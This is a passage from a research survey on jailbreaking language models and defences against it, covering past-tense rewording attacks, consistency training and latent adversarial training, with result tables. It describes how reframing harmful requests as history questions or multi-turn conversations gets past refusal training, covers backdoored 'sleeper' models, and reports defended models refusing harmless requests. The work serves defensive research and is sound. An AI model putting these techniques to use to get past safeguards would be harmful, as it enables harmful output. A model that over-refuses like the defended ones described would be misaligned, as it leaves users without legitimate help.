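| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% | 94% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Putting requests in the past tense raised the success rate on every model according to all three judges, but the size of the increase varied by judge. The Llama-3 judge gave the lowest figure for every model, and its 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less than half of either other judge's figure. The rule-based check is the least trustworthy, because it counted 34% of direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while the other two counted 1%.

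Twenty attempts would help any attacker, so the fairest comparison uses a single attempt. On GPT-4o, one past-tense rewrite succeeded 57% of the time, against 1% for the direct request, so the change of tense accounted for most of the attack's success. For many models, the success rate levelled off after about ten attempts. Llama-3 8B was the most resistant, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran it with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that encourages refusals.

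R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, did worst according to the GPT-4 judge. Its training had stopped nearly every token-search attack, yet it answered reworded questions that any user could type. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't test Zephyr, the comparable model without R2D2 training, so the result can't show whether the training helped a little or not at all.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested GCG suffixes that earlier researchers had optimised on Vicuna, an open model, and scored the results with the Llama-3 judge. On GPT-3.5 Turbo the suffixes succeeded 47% of the time, the same rate as requests reworded in the past tense. On the newer GPT-4o the suffixes succeeded 1% of the time and the past-tense requests 65%. They concluded that later models can resist known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. The figures fit that conclusion, but OpenAI changed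 much else between the two models. Suffixes found on Vicuna may also transfer poorly to GPT-4o for reasons unrelated to safety training, and a new GCG search against GPT-4o might have done better.

OpenAI's o1 models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice a harmful request. Their reasoning summaries often included a warning that a request might be harmful, but the models then treated it as a historical question and answered. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found these answers less specific than those of other models and thought many would be of little use to an attacker. A separate input filter blocked 78% of the present-tense requests to the o1 models but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

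### Which cause explains the gap?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion classify the past-tense attack as a case of mismatched generalisation. Most of the evidence supports them, since the prompts neither dictate how the reply must begin nor forbid the model to refuse. But unlike Base64, the past tense is very ordinary text. If their explanation is right, whether a prompt gets past refusal training depends on how far it is from the refusal examples, however common such text is in pretraining.

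Results for the future tense give some support to this. As scored by the GPT-4 judge, future-tense rewordings were less effective than past-tense ones on all ten models, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet they succeeded only 5% of the time. The other two judges, however, scored the future tense higher on R2D2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal datasets may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent, but they tested neither idea. The paper's appendix prints the past-tense rewriting prompt where the future-tense one should be. This is probably a copying error, since the results for the two tenses differ so much.

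Refusals seem to depend partly on vocabulary. The attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where requests tend to contain more telling words. It also worked better when general knowledge was enough to answer than when the request was very specific, such as a poem praising a particular event. Some of the gap therefore comes from the rewording, which turns a demand for help into a broader question that a historian might ask. Developers want models to answer historians, so the goal of being helpful probably contributes too, even though nothing in the prompt forces a conflict between helpfulness and safety.

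Mismatched generalisation is less useful for predicting which rewording will work next. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, even though translating a request changes its wording far more than changing its tense does. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. This is still a hypothesis, and without an explanation of this kind, developers can't identify gaps in refusal training until someone finds them.

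### What the repair cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They paired 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests with the same short refusal, mixed in different numbers of ordinary conversations, and tested each resulting model on the other 50 requests. The attack figures below come from the GPT-4 judge, and the conversation counts are calculated from the proportions in the paper.

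| Share of past-tense refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Refusal of harmless borderline requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples removed the failure, but the model then refused more than a fifth of harmless requests on related topics. Heavier mixes increased over-refusal without reducing attacks further. The lightest mix left about a quarter of the attacks working and barely raised over-refusal. It compares well with Llama-3 8B, which had a similar attack success rate (27%) and refused 19% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off further.

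This test covers only new requests in a rewording the model had trained on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't test the retrained models on the future tense, other rewordings or other attack families. They already had the future-tense rewrites, and testing on them would have helped to show whether the model had learned about past-tense questions or about harmful intent. The over-refusal test is also incomplete. Its harmless requests shared their topics with the harmful ones, but the most likely damage from this training is refusal of ordinary questions about history, and a set of those would have measured it directly.

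### Tests on newer models

Models from 2025 still had this gap. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), Xu, Ying and colleagues, a different team from the one that wrote *SoK*, tried past-tense rewording on 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, using 100 harmful requests from another public set. It succeeded 56.6% of the time on average, 45% on GPT-5 and 73% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 61% rate on GPT-4o was close to the 57% for a single attempt in the original study, although the requests and the judging differed. Their judge counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse as a success, which pushes the rates up. The comparison also leaves out the same requests asked plainly, so it can't show how much of each rate the change of tense caused.

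They then put a second copy of each model in front of it as a filter, with instructions to rate how likely a request was to be seeking harmful output. On average, the filters let through 75% of the past-tense requests, and GPT-5 let through 73%. GPT-5 gave one request about extortion the most harmless rating available, on the grounds that the question showed an academic interest in history. A shortage of refusal examples doesn't fully explain this, because the filter only had to look for harmful intent and didn't have to be helpful to a user, yet it still judged most of the questions innocent.

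As of October 2026, no published test of past-tense rewording on a text model released that year had turned up, so it is unclear whether the current leading models share the weakness. The closest evidence is Mukhopadhyay (2026), *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, which reports that past-tense rewording also gets recent image generators to produce harmful images. However, this is a single-author preprint, and its abstract and results give different success rates.

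### Questions an ordinary user might ask

Tense is one rewording among many, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion picked it by hand. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found rewordings without choosing them in advance. They started from a harmful question that safety-trained models refuse. A model without safety training wrote 100 long answers to it, and they kept the ones that a judge marked as harmful. For each of these answers, GPT-4o then wrote ten different questions that would lead to it. They neither told GPT-4o to write jailbreaks nor ran a search against the target model, so the questions read like ordinary ones.

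These questions had an attack success rate of 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5, which matched or exceeded the rates of leading jailbreaks. They also worked against two defences that change the prompt slightly, one at random and one by swapping in synonyms. Such defences stop many older jailbreaks, which fail easily when their wording changes.

The rates need some discounting because the procedure can produce up to 1,000 questions for one harmful request, which gives an attacker far more chances than 20 rewrites do. The questions also include details from the harmful answers, which Addepalli and colleagues say make a harmful reply more likely. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would be unlikely to think of some of these details. But Addepalli and colleagues found that simple paraphrases, written without the harmful answers, could also get past GPT-4.

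GPT-4o's safety training had taught it to refuse harmful questions, but it would write harmful questions when given the answers. Addepalli and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn that "B is A". This is a clear case of mismatched generalisation, because the refusal examples go from question to answer and the failure goes the other way. Together with the success of past-tense rewordings, it suggests that safety training can fail on requests close to its own examples, as well as on very different ones such as those encoded in Base64.

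### Why one miss gives a whole answer

Mismatched generalisation can explain why a model doesn't refuse a reworded question at the start, but not why it continues once the answer has turned harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation they called shallow safety alignment, in which refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. As a result, Irpan, Turner and colleagues write in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), an attacker who gets past a refusal in those first steps finds the rest much easier.

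Wei and colleagues had noticed the same thing in refusal suppression. They wrote that once a model has begun an answer, pretraining makes it much more likely to continue than to change direction abruptly. Prefix injection uses this directly, since the attacker dictates the opening words in place of a refusal. With a past-tense question, the model instead starts answering because it doesn't recognise the question as harmful, and it then has little training in how to stop.

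Shallow alignment suggests a fix that doesn't depend on knowing the next jailbreak. Qi and colleagues trained models on harmful answers that turn into refusals partway through, so that a model learns to stop after a bad start, whatever caused it. This could help with past-tense rewordings only if the model recognised the harm while writing. The o1 results give some reason to doubt that it would, because those models had a long stretch of reasoning to recognise the harm and usually answered anyway.

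### Training for consistency directly

Another reply is to train for the property that refusal training fails to produce, a response that stays the same however the user presents the request. Irpan and colleagues call this consistency training. They pair a clean prompt, such as a plain harmful request, with wrapped prompts that put the same request inside a jailbreak. The model answers the clean prompt, and they fine-tune it to give that same answer to the wrapped ones. If $x_0$ is the clean prompt, $X$ is the set containing it and its wrapped versions, and $y$ is the original model's answer to $x_0$, training minimises

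$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{x\in X\setminus\{x_0\}} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. This version is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Chua and colleagues had developed it earlier against sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken opinions. Irpan and colleagues added activation consistency training (ACT), which ignores the answer and penalises the squared distance between the model's latent activations on the two prompts, over the closing tokens that the prompts share.

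For jailbreaks, they took requests from HarmBench and wrapped them in role-plays, added text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the cases where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They trained four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, with its reasoning turned off. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

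| Training | Attack success (ClearHarm) | Attack success (WildguardTest) | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest) | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
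| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that developers normally add to the training data, and expected that adding them would prevent most of these refusals. The two harmless test sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, so the results on them are uncertain by several percentage points either way.

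As a defence against jailbreaks, BCT differs from ordinary adversarial training only in that the model itself writes the refusals it is trained on. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them instead, more attacks succeeded and the model answered more of the harmless prompts (second row of the table). But on the smaller Gemma 3 4B, refusals from an older model worked much better than BCT against ClearHarm, with 3.9% of attacks succeeding compared with 33.7%. Irpan and colleagues say that their evidence for using fresh answers is strong on sycophancy and mixed on jailbreaks.

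The BCT tests leave open whether consistency extends to unseen attacks, because they used "a mix of seen and unseen jailbreaks" with a single rate reported for the mixture. In all five models, BCT cut attack success by a smaller proportion on WildguardTest, which includes jailbreak attempts from outside the study's own wrapping process, than on ClearHarm. For Gemma 2 27B, the cuts were 61% on WildguardTest and 95% on ClearHarm. This may mean weaker protection against unfamiliar attacks, but the two sets also contain different requests.

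The developer still has to supply the wrappers and decide which features of a prompt shouldn't matter. That decision is easy when someone puts a request for a crime inside a role-play, but harder with tense, because some past-tense questions are only about history, and a model that ignored tense completely would refuse them too. Consistency training also copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, so Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model already handled safely. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

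### Consistency training on the model's own answers

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that BCT makes a model memorise surface wording, because it learns from a fixed set of answers. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the jailbreak at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores that answer token by token. With $x$ as the plain request, $\tilde{x}$ as the jailbreak and $\pi_T$ as the frozen copy, the penalty on the token $y_t$ is

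$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the model starts to comply, the frozen copy gives those words a very low probability, because it would have refused, and the penalty is large. If the model refuses as the frozen copy would, the penalty is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 HarmBench requests, each in a jailbreak written by PAIR, and tested them on other requests. They also used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model as an adaptive attacker against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each of 83 requests it hadn't trained on. The last three columns show how the defensive training affected the models' other abilities.

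| Model | Training | Adaptive attack success | Science questions (GPQA) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
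| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The paper gives other averages for attack success against BCT, from 5% to 13%. By any of them, the on-policy version resisted the adaptive attacker better. An attack success rate near zero after 40 attempts by an attacker trained to break the model is a strong result.

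The requests were new, but the attacks came from the same family as those in training. Every training jailbreak was a role-play or an invented scenario of the PAIR kind, and the adaptive attacker worked from examples of the same kind. The result is consistent with the finding that training on a family of attacks protects well against that family. The tests included no token-search strings, ciphers or past-tense questions, so they don't show whether the model had learned in general to ignore how a request is presented. Han and colleagues have better evidence on generalisation from a different task, in which models learned to mention relevant safety warnings. For that task, the researchers trained and tested on separate subject areas, and the on-policy version beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third.

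The loss of ability was not always minimal, despite the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science questions and 22 on mathematics, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on following instructions. BCT did far more damage to gpt-oss-20b, which scored perfectly against attacks but could no longer answer much of anything. The comparison may be unfair to BCT, because Han and colleagues trained with it for five to nine passes over about 100 examples, whereas Irpan and colleagues made a single pass over roughly a thousand and saw no such collapse.

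## Does training against perturbed internal activations repair more than the known failures?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) protects a model against several families of automated jailbreaks without using any jailbreak prompts in training. It also weakens attacks that rewrite a request in fluent language, on which R2D2 had little effect. But people who lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation still succeed most of the time, and LAT does little against requests hidden in code.

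### Why attack a model from the inside?

Adversarial training on prompts can only use prompts that a person or a search has found. Researchers also suspected that fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour without removing it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite studies in which a little extra fine-tuning brought back behaviour that safety training had stopped. They also cite Jain and colleagues, who likened fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. If the comparison is right, a model that refuses a harmful request still has the abilities it needs to answer it. Researchers disagree about how accurate the comparison is, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* mentions other work that found meaningful changes inside models after fine-tuning.

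*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for perturbing activations in particular. There are far too many possible prompts to search, but as a prompt passes through a model's layers, the model represents it more compactly, in terms of the concepts it uses to choose an answer. A role-play and a cipher look nothing alike as text. If both work by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, they may change the activations in similar ways, and one perturbation could stand in for both.

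Some patterns of activation can't arise from any real prompt. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage, because someone who can set the activations directly is a stronger attacker than someone who can only write prompts. A model that withstands every perturbation up to a certain size also withstands every prompt whose effect on the activations is no larger. This is reassuring only if training finds the worst perturbations, and real jailbreaks may move the activations much further than the training allows. Casper and colleagues used the perturbations as a substitute for failures that nobody had foreseen, not to protect a model from people who can edit its activations.

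### From ordinary adversarial training to LAT

The formula for ordinary adversarial training adds the worst-case change to the input, and LAT adds it to the activations instead. To write this down, split the model in two. Let $f$ be the layers up to some point, which turn a prompt $x$ into activations $f(x)$, and let $g$ be the remaining layers, which turn activations into an answer. The objective of LAT is then

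$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ covers the weights of both parts, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed.

For language models, the inner search takes much less computation when it changes the activations instead of the prompt. Because tokens are discrete, GCG has to try hundreds of token swaps at every step. Activations are continuous, so the gradient gives the direction in which to change them to raise the loss. LAT takes a small step in that direction, shrinks the total change back to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer, and repeats. This is projected gradient descent, the same kind of multi-step search that had worked for image classifiers.

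Without the bound $\epsilon$ on the perturbation's size, the search could overwrite the activations completely, and the model would have to learn to refuse whatever the prompt was. With a very small bound, the perturbation changes nothing. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the bound, since a distance in activation space has no obvious meaning. They chose it by trial, as did Sheshadri and colleagues. Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the same batch, to keep them realistic.

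Both teams perturbed the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, Casper and colleagues attacked layer 4. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from attacking several layers at once, each with its own bound on the perturbation, and used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in their jailbreak experiments. They perturbed only the prompt's token positions, because the attack and the model train on different answers to the same prompt.

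Casper and colleagues used the untargeted version in the formula above, where the search pushes the model away from the correct answer in any direction that works. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version, in which the search steers the model towards a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

For jailbreaks, one round of targeted LAT goes as follows:

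1. Take a plain harmful request, a refusal, and a harmful answer to the same request.
2. Search for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely.
3. Keep that perturbation in place and adjust the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Train on harmless conversations as well, or penalise the model when its predictions on them drift from those of the original model.

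Language models wrote all the harmful data. Mistral 7B produced the requests, Zephyr 7B answered them, and Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the refusals. Every jailbreak in the later tests therefore came from a family absent from the training data.

### Tests on unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the activations. They first implanted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input switches on) in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of the three methods. They scored each method on the trade-off between performance on normal inputs and performance on attacks or triggers that were absent from the fine-tuning.

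LAT's advantage was largest on images. The tests used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 18 kinds of attack that differed from those in training. LAT improved resistance to these attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs. It was also 68% better at removing backdoors triggered by a small image patch, and 1.5% better at removing those triggered by a natural feature of the image.

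Ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the image classifier saved during training less robust to the new attacks than the model had been before, although some improved. Tramèr and Boneh saw a similar effect in 2019 when they trained against one type of image change and tested on another. A developer who adds an attack to the training data can't assume that doing so will help even slightly against other attacks.

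On text, the differences were much smaller. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT beat adversarial training on embeddings by about 1%. In Llama 2 7B Chat, LAT made the model forget harmful text more thoroughly on one of two datasets and about equally on the other. LAT removed the same eight implanted backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset, but worse with the other. In some configurations, all three methods, including LAT, left a backdoor more firmly in place than before.

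The comparison is also flawed because Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trying several and keeping the one that gave high scores on both normal and adversarial inputs. A developer can't choose a layer this way for attacks nobody has found yet, so LAT might do less well in practice. Casper and colleagues reported that LAT was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and took more work to configure, and they didn't test it on jailbreaks.

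### Perturbing the embeddings

An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, so training on perturbed embeddings is LAT at the earliest possible point. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues moved the embedding of every token in a harmful request by up to 5–10% of the average embedding's length. They used ten steps of search to make a chosen harmful answer as likely as possible within that limit. Their first method, CAT, then trained the model towards a refusal and away from the harmful answer, with ordinary conversations mixed in, as R2D2 does. Their second method, CAPO, uses a preference loss that also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so it needs no ordinary conversations.

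R2D2's "away" loss fades once an attack stops working. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this loss and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. They instead used a loss that keeps pushing down the probability of the harmful answer, with a cut-off to stop it going too far.

By their count, a full R2D2 run takes about 166 million forward and backward passes through the model, 299 times as many as CAPO's 553,000. A single weight update on Mistral 7B took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either of their methods. They tested models of between two and seven billion parameters against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and report that both methods made the models substantially more robust to all three while keeping them useful. The PAIR result is more informative because PAIR rewrites requests in fluent language, unlike anything in the training. However, the tests used only 40 harmful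 requests, so each request changes a success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier work had measured usefulness. Many general benchmarks run a model without its chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, but safety tests use the template, so the model can behave differently in the two settings. The researchers wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones, gave them to each model with its template, and counted the refusals by hand. R2D2 often refused, and their own models did so much less often. R2D2 had partly learned to refuse a sentence style, which did not show in its MT-Bench score.

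Why should small changes to embeddings protect against new strings of tokens? Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied the question in a much simpler setting, a linear model that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper bound on the model's error under attack, and the bound shrinks as the perturbations in training grow. The intuition is fairly simple. In their setting the embedding is a matrix $W$, so a change $\delta$ to the input moves the embedding by $W\delta$, and

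$$\|W\delta\| \le \sigma_{\max}(W)\,\|\delta\|$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If a model withstands every embedding change up to length $\epsilon$, it withstands every input change up to $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}(W)$.

Real jailbreaks differ from the attack in the theorem, which alters examples already in the prompt. A GCG suffix adds new tokens, and swapping one token for another usually moves the embedding much further than 10% of its length. The theory shows that protection can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it doesn't explain why training on such small perturbations protected against PAIR. Fu and Wang's bound is lowest when $W$ stretches vectors neither too much nor too little, so they added a penalty that evens out its stretching factors. They report a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on six language models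 against six attacks.

### Targeted LAT against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct to compare refusal training alone with refusal training combined with targeted LAT and embedding perturbations of the kind Xhonneux and colleagues use. The table's results for each trained version are averages over three runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The many-shot attack here also uses a GCG string.

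| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training, embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

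Refusal training alone stopped direct requests completely but made PAIR more successful than before, a familiar pattern when a model learns to refuse only the plain form of a request. With LAT added, PAIR's success rate fell to 3.3%. The success rate of prefilling halved, which is relevant to shallow safety alignment because prefilling skips the opening words, where most of a model's refusal training applies. The model also lost 2.6 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

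Sheshadri and colleagues didn't train a version of Llama 3 with embedding attacks and no LAT, so the last column combines the effects of both and can't show how much of the gain came from LAT. They did run that comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat, where adding LAT to the embedding attacks gave the best average resistance. They also tried untargeted LAT, which did about as well as targeted LAT on some attacks and much worse on others.

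Training with LAT took 9 times as many forward and backward passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The practical difference is smaller because hardware can run many of these passes in parallel, but R2D2 still took about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT. On Llama 2, LAT did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked their automatic judge by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. The absolute rates are therefore probably too high, and the comparison between columns is more reliable than any single figure.

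They also tried to break the trained model themselves, which was fairly hard. They succeeded with a message that mentioned a school history lesson, asked about the history of an improvised weapon, and then asked how people make one. This resembles the past-tense rewordings that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found. LAT had protected the model against strings of tokens that no person would write and against prompts that a language model kept revising, but it did not stop this request framed as curiosity about history.

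### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A backdoor is a hard test of whether training can repair an unknown failure, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model behaved normally unless a certain keyword appeared, which made it answer harmful requests. They fine-tuned every model with DPO, a form of preference training, on pairs of harmless and harmful answers without the keyword. In a second version they added targeted LAT, using perturbations that pushed the model to prefer the harmful answers.

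A reward model scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer. With the keyword in the prompt, four of the five backdoored models scored between −12.9 and −4.6 before treatment. After DPO alone, they scored between −8.7 and −1.3, so their backdoors still worked, and DPO made the fifth model's backdoor slightly stronger. After DPO with LAT, the four scored between 0.0 and 2.8. When the training also included approximate triggers that a red team had guessed, the LAT results improved a little further, and LAT worked on the fifth model too.

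This is the clearest evidence that LAT can repair a failure whose cause the developer doesn't know, but the repair was incomplete. Without the keyword, the LAT-trained versions of those four models scored about 4, so the keyword still made their answers worse, and the weakest repair left a gap of almost four points. Sheshadri and colleagues go too far when they suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survived safety training. They knew the hidden behaviour was giving harmful answers, and they trained against harmful answers. Their result doesn't show that LAT would remove a backdoor that triggered behaviour nobody had thought to include in the training.

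### Jailbreaks by people over several turns

Most tests so far have used automated attacks, and nearly all of those send a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red-teamers attack defended models through a chat interface, with no access to the models' internals. The work came from Scale AI, a data company that also sells red-teaming. Up to three people worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, and each person had 30 minutes per request. An attack counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it successful.

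They tested four defences, all on Llama 3 8B Instruct or another model in that family. The first was the LAT model from Sheshadri and colleagues. The second, representation rerouting or circuit breaking, trains a model to move its activations on harmful content away from their original pattern, which disrupts the answer. It doesn't search for a perturbation during training. The third, CYGNET, is a closed model from Gray Swan AI that uses the same idea. The fourth, DERTA, trains the model to refuse at later points in an answer as well as at the start, much like the fix that Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment.

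| Defence | PAIR | GCG | Any of six automated attacks | Human red-teamers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 5.8% | 2.9% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 29.6% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

CYGNET's entry in the automated column comes from its developers and covers a slightly different set of attacks. For the other three models, Li and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked.

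LAT and representation rerouting look about equally strong against automated attacks, but people broke LAT on 181 of the 240 requests and representation rerouting on 124. CYGNET was better than representation rerouting against automated attacks and worse against people. So a lower automated success rate doesn't show that a defence is stronger against people. The group of red-teamers changed from one defence to the next, so part of the difference between LAT and representation rerouting may come from differences in their skill.

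More than nine in ten of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The harmful examples in LAT's training are single, openly harmful requests, and the perturbations start from the activations those requests produce. In a gradual conversation each message can look harmless, so the model may never reach the kind of activations that its training covered. This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't test it, and the human and automated attacks also differed in other ways. The red-teamers could try again, choose between three randomness settings, and adapt to the model's answers, which the automated attacks mostly couldn't do. Li and colleagues warn against reading the table as a one-to-one comparison.

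They didn't have people attack an undefended Llama 3, either, so the table can't show how much LAT slowed attackers down. The red-teamers' comments give a rough idea. Most said the LAT model was harder to break than others they had worked on, and successful attacks on it took longest. One who knew the ordinary Llama 3 well found the LAT model only slightly harder to break and said the same tactics worked on both.

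Each defence had its own weak points. Asking the model for a harmless text and then asking it to reverse the meaning often worked on CYGNET but almost never on LAT, where asking for a change of tone or format worked better. With representation rerouting, certain words triggered gibberish, so the red-teamers gave those words new names. Changing where the training acts seems to have changed which attacks work, but successful attacks on every defence took red-teamers less than 20 minutes on average.

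Comments on usefulness were also poor. Several people found that once the LAT model had refused a harmful question, it refused harmless ones too, and they couldn't get it to cooperate again. One thought all the defended models were so cautious that an ordinary user would switch to another. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 99.8% compliance with harmless requests, but their test used single messages, so a model that stops cooperating partway through a conversation would still pass.

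### Are LAT's training attacks too narrow?

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that LAT's perturbations may be too much alike to cover everything a jailbreak can do. Targeted LAT pushes the model towards a harmful answer fixed in advance, and related methods delete the model's tendency to refuse. Both mostly produce plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play, hypothetical scenarios, code and answers in other languages, and the model is never trained to refuse from those states.

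Their method looks for many perturbations at once, with no target answer. It adds each direction $v_1,\dots,v_K$ to the activations at an early layer and averages the resulting shift at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. This gives a vector $c_k$ for each direction. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the method adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm $\|C\|_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values.

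That choice rewards large shifts that are also different from each other. For example, the nuclear norm of two shifts of length 1 is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Because the score averages over requests, a direction scores well only if it moves many requests the same way. After the search, training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to answer harmless ones as the original model would. Chen and colleagues report that the learned directions produced recognisably different kinds of harmful answer, including code, role-play and replies in other languages, although the search used no examples of these.

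They compared the method with targeted LAT on three open models. The table shows the results on Mistral 7B Instruct. The attack rows give StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer. CodeChameleon hides an encrypted request in a programming task, and the multilingual attack puts the request in another language.

| Mistral 7B Instruct | Undefended | Targeted LAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
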